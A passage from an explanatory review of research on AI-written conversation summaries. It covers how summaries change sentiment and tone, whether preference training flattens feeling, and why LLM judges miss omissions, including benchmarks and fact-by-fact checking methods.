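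Outsiders cannot settle these questions by repeating the study, because the calls are private. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar work for Observe.AI, which sells software to call centres and has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary summaries need correction. In *Mitigating Bias in AI Call Summaries*, a post on the company's website, they recommend BlindSpot for choosing models and monitoring their summaries. They also concede that some of the patterns reflect the trade-off between concision and detail rather than flaws in the models.

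## Changes of sentiment and tone

The summary of the shipping meeting softened Sam's "furious" to "had complained". An annotator could record this as a changed meaning, but that label wouldn't show that the feeling had been weakened. Studies of sentiment, the positive or negative feeling a text expresses, often fail to distinguish three properties that can change separately.

| Property | What it describes | A summary that changes it |
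|---|---|---|
| Balance | How much of the content is positive, neutral or negative | "Lee is worried about the bug. Customers are furious." Nothing positive is left. |
| Strength | How intense each feeling is | "Customers had complained." This is still negative, but much milder. |
| Course | How a speaker's feelings change during the conversation | "Sam was relieved, then warned that customers were furious." The warning came first. |

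A measure of sentiment can easily miss a change in tone. A count of negative statements, for example, would stay the same if a summary replaced "furious" with "complained", because both words are negative.

### Feeling and manner in customer calls

Four of BlindSpot's dimensions concern feeling or manner. The table gives each dimension's average fidelity gap (the distance between the labels' shares in the call and in the summary) and the models with the smallest and largest gaps.

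| Dimension | Average gap | Smallest gap | Largest gap | Label coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.193 | 0.154 (GPT-4o mini) | 0.242 (Claude Sonnet 4) | 82.6 |
| Emotion shift | 0.329 | 0.281 (o4-mini) | 0.368 (GPT-4o mini) | not applicable |
| Politeness | 0.222 | 0.207 (Claude Sonnet 4) | 0.242 (Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite) | 94.6 |
| Urgency | 0.144 | 0.134 (o3-mini) | 0.159 (DeepSeek-R1) | 92.5 |

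The sentiment labels run from "very positive" to "very negative", with separate labels for neutral remarks and plain information. The sentiment gap therefore combines changes in the balance of positive and negative statements with changes in their strength. It also treats all labels as equally far apart, so changing a very negative statement to a negative one can widen the gap as much as changing it to a very positive one.

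Emotion shift compares the sentiment of each proposition in the summary with that of the turns it came from, and records whether the summary preserved, amplified, weakened, reversed, narrowed or invented that sentiment. Despite its name, it does not track anyone's feelings over time. As with the order of events, the gap measures the distance from an ideal summary, so a gap of 0.329 means that about a third of the labels recorded some change, whether the model exaggerated the feelings or softened them.

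GPT-4o mini had the smallest gap for sentiment and the largest for emotion shift. Across the 20 models, the two gaps had a correlation of −0.75, so models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. The results therefore do not identify a model that is best at conveying feeling. One possible explanation for the correlation is that a summary drawn from a representative mix of turns contains more emotional statements than one made up mostly of facts, which gives the model more chances to change a feeling.

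The conflict between the paper's two results tables also affects these dimensions. The detailed table gives gaps of 0.50 for sentiment, 0.69 for politeness and 0.81 for urgency, with label coverage of only 19% for urgency. If the main table describes the turns that a summary drew on and the detailed table describes the summary's own wording, models often use urgent turns but lose the urgency when they reword them. For example, "I need to cancel this fraudulent transaction right now!" might become "The customer asked to cancel a transaction." But lost urgency can hardly explain a gap as large as 0.81, because most turns in a call are not urgent. GPT-4o may have applied the urgency labels differently to turns and to propositions. The detailed table's figure for emotion shift, 0.128, doesn't help resolve the conflict, because it matches the paper's result for a different measure of distance.

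Mayilvaghanan and colleagues also report that the models consistently gave too much of the summary to negative sentiment and too little to rapport-building and concrete instructions. They describe the result as a simplified story centred on the problem. A summary can be skewed in this way without exaggerating anything. Two of the six turns in the shipping meeting are negative, but a summary that quoted only turns 2, 3 and 4 word for word would be two-thirds negative, because it would leave out Dana's approval and Sam's relief.

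The paper's examples include summaries that weakened a customer's feelings. A customer who could not get into the account that held her money told the agent "i'm panicking" and "this is ridiculous". Claude Sonnet 4 described her as "frustrated" in its first summary, and o4-mini mentioned no feeling at all in its first summary, apparently of the same call. Both models quoted the panic after receiving the corrective prompt, which includes an instruction not to amplify, weaken or neutralise emotions. With that prompt, o4-mini also reported her relief at the end.

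### The course of a speaker's feelings

*Dialogue Summarization with Emotion Dynamics Using Topic- and Participant-Centric Decomposition* (Xiang, Neerincx and Tan, 2026) measures whether a summary preserves the course of each speaker's feelings by comparing two sequences of emotions. One comes from labels on the speaker's turns, and the other from the summary. The possible labels are neutral, happiness, sadness, surprise, excited, frustration and anger.

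The method first removes consecutive repeated labels. Suppose in a longer version of the shipping meeting, Sam's turns are labeled neutral, neutral, frustration, frustration, neutral and happiness. The compressed sequence is neutral → frustration → neutral → happiness. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, then lists the emotions that the summary attributes to Sam. If the summary describes Sam as calm, then frustrated, then happy, the second sequence is neutral → frustration → happiness.

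The first comparison uses edit distance, $d$, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that would turn one sequence into the other. With $g$ for the sequence from the conversation and $p$ for the one from the summary,

$$\text{edit similarity} = 1 - \frac{d(p,g)}{\max(|p|,|g|)} .$$

Adding the missing "neutral" takes one edit, so the similarity is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75.

The other comparisons look at shorter patterns. Let $T_p$ and $T_g$ be the sets of transitions, such as neutral → frustration, in the two sequences. Jaccard similarity is the number of transitions they share divided by the number that appear in either:

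$$\text{Jaccard similarity} = \frac{|T_p \cap T_g|}{|T_p \cup T_g|}$$

Sam's two sequences share one transition out of four, which gives 0.25. Cosine similarity compares how often each transition occurs, and here it is $1/(\sqrt{2}\sqrt{3})$, or 0.41. N-gram overlap is the share of the conversation's single emotions, pairs and triples that also appear in the summary's sequence.

These measures can give a reasonable summary a low score. "Sam was frustrated at first but happy by the end" is a fair account, and its only transition is frustration → happiness. Because it skips the neutral stretch in between, it shares no transition with the conversation, and its Jaccard and cosine similarities are both zero.

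Xiang and colleagues tested the measures on 26 four-person meetings from AMI and 150 two-actor dialogues from the IEMOCAP collection. Their system summarises each topic and each participant separately, then merges the results. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the summaries. In the table, "plain" means the system received only the transcript with speakers' names, and "guided" means it also received an emotion label for every turn and an instruction to preserve how feelings changed during the conversation.

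| Measure | Meetings, plain | Meetings, guided | Acted dialogues, plain | Acted dialogues, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit similarity | 0.065 | 0.106 | 0.214 | 0.286 |
| N-gram overlap | 0.377 | 0.540 | 0.382 | 0.468 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.148 | 0.250 | 0.131 | 0.216 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.167 | 0.295 | 0.203 | 0.313 |

The guided summaries did better on every measure, but they were scored against the same labels that the system had received. For the acted dialogues, people supplied those labels. When the system instead used labels from Emotion-LLaMA, an emotion-recognition model, edit similarity fell to 0.221 and n-gram overlap to 0.373, almost the same as with the plain transcript. The improvement on these dialogues therefore depended largely on accurate emotion labels, which an ordinary notetaker would not have.

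The meeting results are harder to interpret. AMI has no human emotion labels, so Emotion-LLaMA's labels were used as the reference. On the acted dialogues, this model had often mistaken other emotions for neutral or happiness. In the meetings, it recorded an average of 19.9 changes of emotion per speaker, of which 19.5 were between neutral and happiness. Some of these changes may be recognition errors.

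The number of changes also limits the edit similarity a short summary can reach. A speaker with 20 changes has a sequence of 21 emotions. A summary that named two of them in the right order would need 19 insertions, so it would score 2/21, or about 0.10. The guided system averaged 0.106. Its low score for meetings is therefore better evidence that the summaries were short than that they misrepresented anyone's feelings.

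Humans also did not check how Llama 3.1 8B labelled the emotions in the summaries. If it labelled "Lee was concerned" as frustration, the measures would count that error as a fault in the summary. The same model wrote the summaries in the table, and it might label its own phrasing differently from a human reader. Even correct labels would not capture how strong an emotion was, because the seven labels do not distinguish mild anger from fury.

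### Changes of framing in interviews and reviews

Balance is easier to measure, at least roughly. Alessa and colleagues checked whether summaries changed a text's framing, by which they mean its overall sentiment. They used GPT-4o mini to classify each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The two labels differed in 21.86% of pairs on average, but this figure combines two very different kinds of text. For the broadcast interviews alone, the average over the four models is 23.8%.

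| Change in interview summaries (%) | GPT-3.5-turbo | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative to neutral | 11.2 | 8.9 | 9.9 | 13.1 |
| Neutral to negative | 8.6 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| Positive to neutral | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Neutral to positive | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Any change | 24.8 | 21.9 | 22.1 | 26.2 |

Most of the changes were between negative and neutral. Every model made negative interviews neutral more often than it made neutral ones negative, but for Llama 3 8B the difference was less than one percentage point. Reversals between positive and negative were rare, at under 1% for each model.

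The sentiment changes in summaries of product reviews had a clearer direction and mostly toned down praise. The most common change was from positive to neutral, at 6.2% to 7.4% for three of the models and 21.2% for Phi-3-mini. Changes from neutral to negative stayed below 1%. A product review has one author and usually a verdict, so these results may not apply to conversations.

Some of the apparent changes are probably classification errors. When Alessa and colleagues checked GPT-4o mini's labels on 500 product reviews, 92% matched the customers' star ratings. If it made independent errors on 8% of sources and 8% of summaries, the labels would differ in about 15% of pairs even if no summary had changed the sentiment. Three of the four models had apparent change rates of 14.5% to 16% on the reviews. A review that is hard to classify probably has a summary that is hard to classify too, so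 the errors are unlikely to be fully independent, and 15% is a rough upper estimate.

Alessa and colleagues did not check the classifier on interviews, where a single label for a long discussion with several speakers is even less certain. Errors near the border between neutral and negative would produce changes in both directions, similar to those in the table. Classifying human-written summaries of the same interviews would give a useful comparison.

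When Alessa and colleagues told three models to preserve the original sentiment and avoid framing bias, the share of interview summaries that changed the sentiment fell by only about one percentage point for each model. Making negative words less likely during generation raised that share for all three.

### Whether preference training makes summaries neutral

Many language models go through preference training, in which people compare pairs of outputs and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, argue that this training removes feeling from summaries. They report that it reduced the variance, or spread, of sentiment scores by 30 to 40%. They tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on Reddit posts and news articles, and state that they did not examine dialogue.

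Three annotators also compared 50 pairs of summaries, using a scale on which lower ratings meant more neutral wording. The average rating was 3.4 for summaries written before preference training and 2.1 for those written after it. This supports the claim that some flattening occurred. A drop in variance alone would be weaker evidence, because variance would also fall if every summary became equally angry.

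The proposed explanation is less convincing. In the usual form of preference training, a reward model predicts which outputs people will like. The summarising model learns to earn a high reward, $R$, while a penalty discourages it from moving too far from its starting version, which has learned only from example summaries. For a source $x$ and a summary $y$, training maximises the average of

$$R(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

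where $\pi$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to the summary, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the starting version gives to it, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Krasitskii and colleagues blame the penalty for the loss of feeling, arguing that it suppresses rare and unpredictable words, which often carry emotion.

But the starting version had the most varied sentiment of all the versions, with a variance of 0.210. A stronger pull towards it should bring that variety back. The model that maximises the expression above has

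$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta} .$$

As $\beta$ grows, the last factor approaches 1 and the trained model approaches the starting version. The measured variance moved in the opposite direction. The table also includes direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from the pairs without a separate reward model and has its own $\beta$ with a similar role.

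| Method | $\beta$ | Sentiment variance | Change from the starting version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model and penalty | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% |
| Reward model and penalty | 0.10 | 0.121 | −42% |
| Reward model and penalty | 0.20 | 0.073 | −65% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% |

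Krasitskii and colleagues do not address this contradiction. Emotional words may well be rare, but the penalty does not push the model to use them less often than its starting version did. A reward model that scored neutral wording higher could explain the flattening, but a stronger penalty should then have reduced the effect. The trend in the table therefore needs some other explanation, such as a problem in training or measurement.

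The table also disagrees with the fall of 30 to 40% given in the text. None of the three settings with a reward model produced a fall in that range, although their average is 40%. The paper also attributes about 82% of the suppression of emotional words to the penalty, but its table of attributions shows that 82% of the penalty's own effect on those words was negative. The same table gives 58% for the reward model and 75% for a third part of the training method, so these figures are not shares of one total.

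*Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (2026), which the same researchers published two months earlier, attributes 62% of the suppression to the penalty. It reports variances of 0.58, 0.51 and 0.44 for the same three penalty strengths. These figures may be on a different scale, but the relative change also differs. Between the weakest and strongest penalty, variance fell by 24% in the earlier paper and by 60% in the later one. The earlier paper gives the same explanation and leaves the same contradiction unresolved.

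Krasitskii and colleagues also tried relaxing the penalty for emotional words. In the later paper, variance rose from 0.121 to 0.158 or 0.167, depending on how far they relaxed it. They report that the drift fell by 18% and 22%, but the new variances would recover 42% and 52% of the variance that training had removed. The rise fits the trend in the table but does not explain why a pull towards a more expressive model would make summaries less expressive. Preference training may still flatten summaries, but these papers do not establish by how much or why.

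### Exaggerated complaints and flattened feelings

BlindSpot's finding that call summaries contain too much negative sentiment is compatible with the claim that trained models write neutral summaries. The finding concerns the share of content that is negative, whereas variance in sentiment also depends on how strong the sentiment is. A summary can therefore have a larger share of negative content than the call while expressing less emotion.

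Suppose a reader scores the six turns of the shipping meeting from −2 (very negative) to +2 (very positive) and gives them 0, −1, −2, 0, +1 and +1. A model summarizes the meeting as "Lee was worried about the login bug. Customers had complained. The team will ship on Friday." The reader scores these sentences −1, −1 and 0. The share of negative scores has risen from one-third to two-thirds, but the variance has fallen from 1.14 to 0.22 because the summary omits the fury and the positive remarks.

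This would be a natural result of writing about the problem in a businesslike style. The summariser would keep the complaint because it is the reason for the call, leave out the thanks and reassurance, and describe the complaint in milder words than the customer used. The description of the panicking customer as "frustrated" fits this explanation. It is still a hypothesis, because BlindSpot's calls are very different material from the Reddit posts and news articles, and no study here measured both the balance and the strength of sentiment in the same conversations. The interviews do not resolve the question either, since their summaries changed in both directions and a label for overall sentiment cannot show a loss of strength.

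A direct test would have people rate the direction and strength of each feeling separately, in the same calls and their summaries, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote each summary. A company that counts unhappy customers needs the balance between positive and negative feelings to be right, while an employee deciding whom to call back first needs to know how upset each customer was. A summary can give the employee that information by keeping the speaker's own word. "Sam said customers were furious" takes no more words than "Sam said customers had complained".

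## Why language models miss omissions when they judge summaries

An LLM judge can check the sentence "Dana said customers had complained" against the transcript of the shipping meeting, but nothing in the summary prompts it to look for Sam's missing sign-off. Fox and colleagues suggest this is why LLM judges miss omissions. If they are right, rewording the judge's instructions should help very little, and giving it a list of facts to look for should help much more.

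### Finding deleted lines

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can spot omissions in texts other than summaries. They deleted about a tenth of the lines or numbers from poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer code, then gave 14 models both versions and asked for the missing items. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning had the best average F1 score across the three kinds of text, at 71.2%, while GPT-4o scored 42.0%. No model scored above 40% on code.

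Three of the models also did the opposite task, in which the researchers inserted lines about Harry Potter instead of deleting any. All three scored nearly 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. Their scores for deleted lines were far lower:

| Model (F1, %) | Poems | Poems, gaps marked | Code | Code, gaps marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 | 87.4 | 35.7 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.2 | 50.4 | 31.3 | 46.8 |
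| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 | 60.7 | 29.0 | 46.8 |

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is the models' attention mechanism. For each token, this mechanism calculates how relevant the other available tokens are and draws information from the most relevant ones. It can pick out an inserted line but not a deleted one, which leaves no tokens behind. To test this idea, the researchers put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something, and every score in the table rose.

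The test is suggestive, but the marker also shows where each gap is and how many there are, which makes the task easier whatever the cause of the difficulty. The comparison with insertions is also uneven, because a line about Harry Potter would stand out in most poems even if the model never compared the two versions. Inserting lines from similar poems would have been fairer.

The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A model that can run code could also write a short program to compare the two versions line by line, but this wouldn't work for summaries, which reword their source and leave out most of it on purpose. The judge has to recognise a fact in different words and decide which omissions matter. Scores also tended to be lower when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging because a good summary may lack only one important fact.

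### Medical notes with one known error

To test judges on omissions, researchers need summaries that they know lack a particular fact. Fox and colleagues made 500 pairs of medical notes from the repaired clinicians' notes described earlier. Each pair has a clean note and a copy with one error. Of the copies, 298 omit a fact and 202 add or alter a statement. The main analysis excludes five pairs whose consultations the researchers had used to develop prompts, leaving 293 omissions, 202 other errors and 112 clean notes.

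Removing a fact was hard because medical notes repeat information. A model first located every passage that stated each fact, and 574 of 1,791 facts (32%) appeared in more than one place. Fox and colleagues then tried to remove some facts completely and others only in part. Models from different families checked the results and confirmed 71 of 126 complete removals and 114 of 151 partial ones. Most failed complete removals had left the fact somewhere in the note or made the text read unnaturally. The researchers discarded all 92 failures and added pairs from earlier versions of the benchmark.

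Of the 293 omissions, 150 remove the fact completely, 86 leave a fragment of it, and 57 leave a full restatement elsewhere in the note. All the added and altered statements come from an earlier version, so differences in construction could have affected the comparison. But the gap between the two kinds of error grew slightly when the researchers counted only the newly built omissions.

Independent doctors might not regard the missing facts as faults in the notes. This is the larger uncertainty, and Fox and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the study has checked it.

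### How eight judges did

Fox and colleagues built eight judges from one GPT-family model by varying three choices: whether the judge checked only that the transcript supported the note or also checked for important omissions, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether the researchers used a single answer or combined eight. They had the model answer without reasoning first, to reflect the cost and speed limits of real use.

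Their main measure, paired discrimination, shows how often a judge scores the flawed note below its clean twin, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{paired discrimination} = \frac{\text{pairs ordered correctly} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The best of the eight judges ranked 43% of the omission pairs correctly and tied on 41%. Counting ties as half, that gives a score of about 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In practice, nobody has an error-free version of the same note to compare against, so the table also shows how often each judge flagged a note shown on its own.

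| What the judge checks | Answer | Answers combined | Paired: added or altered | Paired: omissions | Notes with an omission flagged (%) | Clean notes flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6 | 8.9 |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6 | 7.4 |
| Support | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
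| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3 | 31.8 |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3 | 32.1 |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3 | 6.5 |

The first four judges had no instruction to look for omissions and unsurprisingly found few. The last four are the fairer test, and they still did much better on added or altered content (0.79 to 0.94) than on omissions (0.54 to 0.63). Two of them flagged about 40% of the notes that had an omission, but also about a third of the clean notes, so their flags are almost useless.

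Judges may notice some omissions and consider them harmless, but this can explain only part of why they score lower on omissions than on added or altered content. The best judge scored 0.568 on peripheral omissions and 0.683 on critical ones, graded with the rubric described earlier. Even the higher score is far below its 0.939 on added or altered content.

Fox and colleagues also tested two of the designs on a second model family, Gemini, and again found omissions harder to detect than other errors. The designs scored 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions and over 0.95 on other errors. One was usable on single notes, flagging about 20% of those with an omission and no more than 3.6% of the clean ones. The researchers could not switch off Gemini's reasoning, so they could not tell whether the improvement came from the reasoning or from the model itself.

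### Remedies that made little difference

The table shows the effect of three simple remedies. Asking the judge about completeness and having it give a score instead of a yes or no each raised paired discrimination on omissions by 0.05 on average. Combining eight answers raised it by less than 0.04. These changes mostly made the judge flag more notes of both kinds or fewer of both.

Changing the prompt's wording had a similarly small effect. Fox and colleagues also tested a judge from their company's product, whose prompt contained the line "omissions are NOT errors". Removing the line changed the judge's score on omissions from 0.518 to 0.505. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the score to 0.556, and the judge flagged 25.6% of the notes with omissions, up from 16.4%. False alarms stayed at 12.1%, so the improvement was real, but the judge still missed about three-quarters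 of the notes with omissions.

The researchers then tried GEPA, a program that runs a prompt on examples, has a model study the mistakes, and rewrites the prompt. For one of the best judges they had, the new prompt did well enough on the examples used to select it to pass a rule fixed in advance, but it gained only 0.004 on consultations held back for the final test. For another, an apparent gain of 0.052 became a loss of 0.023. Anyone who optimises a judge should therefore keep some examples out of the whole process.

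Letting the model reason helped more. On the held-back consultations, it raised a plain judge's score on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670. It also raised scores on added and altered content, so the gap between the two kinds of error did not close. Reasoning made almost no difference when the judge used a carefully handwritten prompt with eight worked examples.

### Checking the note fact by fact

The largest improvement came from replacing the question "Is anything missing?" with a series of narrower ones. Fox and colleagues' first working version is a pipeline with four steps:

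1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. It found about 39 per consultation.
2. A second model removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity.
3. The judge decides whether each fact is fully present, partly present or absent, and the pipeline looks again for any it calls absent.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

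For the shipping meeting, the list would include "Sam must sign off before the release". The judge would then check the summary for that statement and find it missing.

The last step matters because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes the percentage of facts a note covers. In a test on held-out consultations, clean notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. With false alarms held at 2.1%, a threshold on this percentage caught 7.6% of the flawed notes, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same verdicts.

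The second working version is a single prompt that GEPA wrote during an early search. It instructs the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check each one. The prompt did poorly when the judge could not reason, probably because it had no room to follow the instruction. With reasoning, the judge gave nearly all clean notes 10 out of 10, so the researchers could flag any note that scored lower. They ran the judge three times and took the majority verdict.

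| | Pipeline | Single prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% (72 of 293) | 36.9% (108 of 293) |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% (60 of 151) | 58.9% (89 of 151) |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% (3 of 112) | 6.2% (7 of 112) |
| Paired discrimination, omissions | 0.795 | 0.670 |
| Paired discrimination, added or altered content | 0.661 | 0.978 |
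| What the user receives | The missing fact, its severity and a quotation | A score below 10 |
| Reported cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

Suppose a clinic checks 1,000 notes, of which 300 lack an important fact. At these rates, the pipeline would flag about 93 notes, 74 of them correctly. The single prompt would flag about 154, 111 of them correctly. Both methods would miss well over half of the flawed notes.

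The pipeline's flags are easier to act on, since a doctor can look for one named allergy much faster than they can reread a whole note. But like other measures of completeness, the pipeline needs a separate check for false statements. The cost difference may also be smaller than it looks. The single prompt is listed as one call, and if $0.046 covers only one call, the three-run version costs about $0.14. The pipeline's price falls to $0.14 when several notes share a list of facts.

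Two further tests suggest why the method works. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, its result on held-back omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler pipeline with a similar list and a separate verdict on each fact reached 0.786. The list therefore accounted for about a third of the improvement, and the rest came with the separate verdicts. This fits the original hypothesis only partly, because the judge needs to know which facts to look for but also needs to answer in a form that keeps a single missing fact from being overlooked in an overall impression.

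The benchmark may favour the pipeline, because Fox and colleagues built both by listing facts from the transcript. They respond that a separate method, with its own prompts and a different model to list the facts, did about as well on paired discrimination. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline's and the best ordinary judge's results differed, without knowing which result came from which, and agreed with the pipeline's result every time. However, the physician was one of the paper's authors, and ten notes is a very small sample. The researchers also chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the results.

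The rates changed greatly on notes from commercial AI scribes. The researchers ran both versions on 87 notes with a verified omission and 174 in which reviewers had not confirmed any fault. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the first group and 22.4% of the second, while the single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the earlier review missed. With a new threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the first group and 5.2% of the second. A company would therefore need to set its own threshold using notes that people had checked. When the pipeline flagged a note with a verified omission, it usually named the fact that reviewers had found missing (34 of 45 notes, according to a rough comparison of the wording).

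### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Both versions failed almost completely when the note also stated the missing fact elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of these 57 notes, and the single prompt flagged four (7%), which is about its false-alarm rate. They failed because both check whether the fact appears anywhere in the note, and the other mention satisfies that check.

In one of the paper's examples, an important finding is missing from the examination section, but the doctor's impression further down still refers to it. Fox and colleagues treat this as an error because someone who reads only the examination section will be misled. Across the benchmark, 55 of the 61 surviving restatements of deleted passages were under a different heading from the passage they restated.

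This report, though, defines an omission as content that the summary lacks, and these 57 notes contain the content, which would be better described as "misplaced". Without these notes, the pipeline's detection rate rises to 30.5% and the single prompt's to 44.1%. Ordinary judges are still weak at detecting omissions, since the best of the eight reached only 0.690 on facts that were completely removed.

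Misplaced facts can still cause harm. Suppose the notes of the shipping meeting mention Sam's sign-off in the discussion but leave it out of the list of actions. Sam may read only the list and miss it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but have not tested this. It would mean asking "Do the actions include Sam's sign-off?" as well as "Do the notes mention it?"

### Tests in which judges seem to do better

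Ramnath and colleagues report a much higher figure for one judge, GPT-5. They asked it, for each turn of a conversation, whether the summary had missed that turn. GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 82.9% for whole summaries, its best result on any of their error types. The method resembles the fact-by-fact one, except that the items to check are the turns of the conversation.

The same procedure worked far less well with other models. Llama 3.1 70B reached 64.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 60.3% and Qwen2.5 32B 54.8%. Claude's accuracy on individual turns was only 58.5%, so combining many verdicts into one does not explain its low score. Asking about one turn at a time is therefore not enough on its own.

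The task is also easier than finding a missing fact, because a summary only has to acknowledge each turn. On the same measure, Fox and colleagues' pipeline would score 61% and their single prompt 65%. Both scores are low partly because they chose strict thresholds to limit false alarms.

Another apparently favourable result comes from *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an Airbnb study that compared a GPT-4o judge with human annotators on 522 customer-support cases. Both answered fixed yes-or-no questions, and their answers were scored against an expert's. The researchers conclude that the judge outperformed the annotators on almost every measure. In judging whether the summary covered the customer's issue, it was 97.4% accurate, compared with 95.9% for the annotators.

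Accuracy is not very informative here because most of the summaries were good. The published percentages are consistent with only 27 summaries that failed to cover the issue. The judge would then have caught 16 of them with one false alarm, and the annotators would have caught 17 with nine false alarms. The judge was more precise, but it was no better at finding omissions. For summaries that left out the support agent's promises, the percentages are consistent with the judge catching 7 of 12 and the annotators 4 of 12, but this sample is too small to show much.

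The question about promises has a more serious flaw, because it can detect a partly reported promise but not one that is missing altogether. The published prompt tells the judge to answer "Yes", meaning complete, if the summary mentions no specific promise or follow-up. If an agent promised to call back on Monday and the summary left this out, a judge following the prompt would pass the summary.

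*Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports balanced accuracy of at least 89% for P-MESA, an LLM judge that rates how well a meeting summary suits a particular reader. Completeness is one of P-MESA's seven criteria, but the results table has no column for it and instead has one for "personal preferences", a criterion the researchers say they dropped. This may be a labelling mistake, but as published, the 89% does not show that P-MESA can detect omissions. The test also covered only 48 summaries.

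Fixed questions explain some of these results, though a question helps only if it points to the missing fact. In tests by Fox and colleagues, a judge that rated notes on several general qualities scored only 0.568 on omissions. A second judge answered about 25 questions drawn from the transcript and scored 0.647, barely above the best ordinary judge. A third checked about 62 facts and scored 0.817, but it also flagged 98.7% of clean notes, because no sensible note contains everything on so long a list.

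Customer support suits fixed questions better than most settings because nearly every case has a problem and a response, so a company knows in advance what the summary should contain. Fixed questions would also work for meetings where people make decisions. A judge could ask what the group decided, what conditions it attached, and who has to do what by when. The question about conditions would lead the judge to Sam's sign-off, but none of the three would lead it to the cancellations.

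### Changing the source instead of questioning the judge

COVERAGE-TRACE, a method from Karkehabadi and colleagues, changes one fact in the source and measures whether the summary becomes less likely, so it doesn't have to ask a model for a verdict. Suppose "Sam signs off first" in the shipping transcript becomes "Lee signs off first". The summary "The team will ship on Friday if Sam signs off" becomes less likely because it no longer matches the transcript, but "The team will ship on Friday" stays as likely as before, which suggests that it left out the condition.

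A language model can measure this fit because it assigns a probability to each token, given the preceding text. For a source $X$ and a summary $S$ with tokens $s_1, \dots, s_T$, the average log-probability is

$$\ell(S \mid X) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(s_t \mid X, s_{<t}),$$

where $s_{<t}$ stands for the summary's earlier tokens. If $X'$ is the altered source, the effect of the change is

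$$\Delta = \ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X').$$

A large drop suggests that the summary covers the fact, and a small one suggests an omission. The researchers average the result over up to three replacements so that it depends less on any one.

The test used 80 pairs of summaries from QMSum, a collection of meetings. One summary in each pair contained a chosen fact, such as a quantity or the reason for a decision, and the other left it out. Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters calculated the probabilities. The results are AUROC scores, the chance that a summary with the omission ranks as more suspicious than one without it, and guessing would score 0.5.

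| Change to the source | AUROC, range over four models |
|---|---|
| Replace the fact once | 0.713–0.779 |
| Replace it in up to three ways and average | 0.764–0.825 |
| Use replacements meant for other items | 0.533–0.553 |
| Delete the fact | 0.731–0.787 |
| Delete something unrelated | 0.493–0.527 |
| Replace the fact, then subtract the effect of a paraphrase | 0.591–0.624 |

An entailment model that compared the fact with the summary scored 0.640, the highest of the other methods tested. The tests with mismatched replacements and unrelated deletions show that the signal comes from the chosen fact, not from just any change to the source.

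In the last row, rewording a fact without changing its meaning also made the summaries less likely, and subtracting this effect removed much of the signal. The method therefore responds partly to shared wording and may work worse on heavily reworded summaries.

The comparison methods were also fairly weak. Several were simplified local versions, and none used a leading commercial model as a judge. The source passages had at most 3,500 characters, a small part of a normal meeting. COVERAGE-TRACE needs token probabilities for a given summary, which not every commercial service provides. It could replace the step in which a judge looks for each fact, but someone would still have to choose the facts.

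### Whether people have the same weakness

People miss omissions too, but perhaps no more often than they miss other errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment (Biro et al., 2025) in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients with errors planted in the drafts. The physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors.

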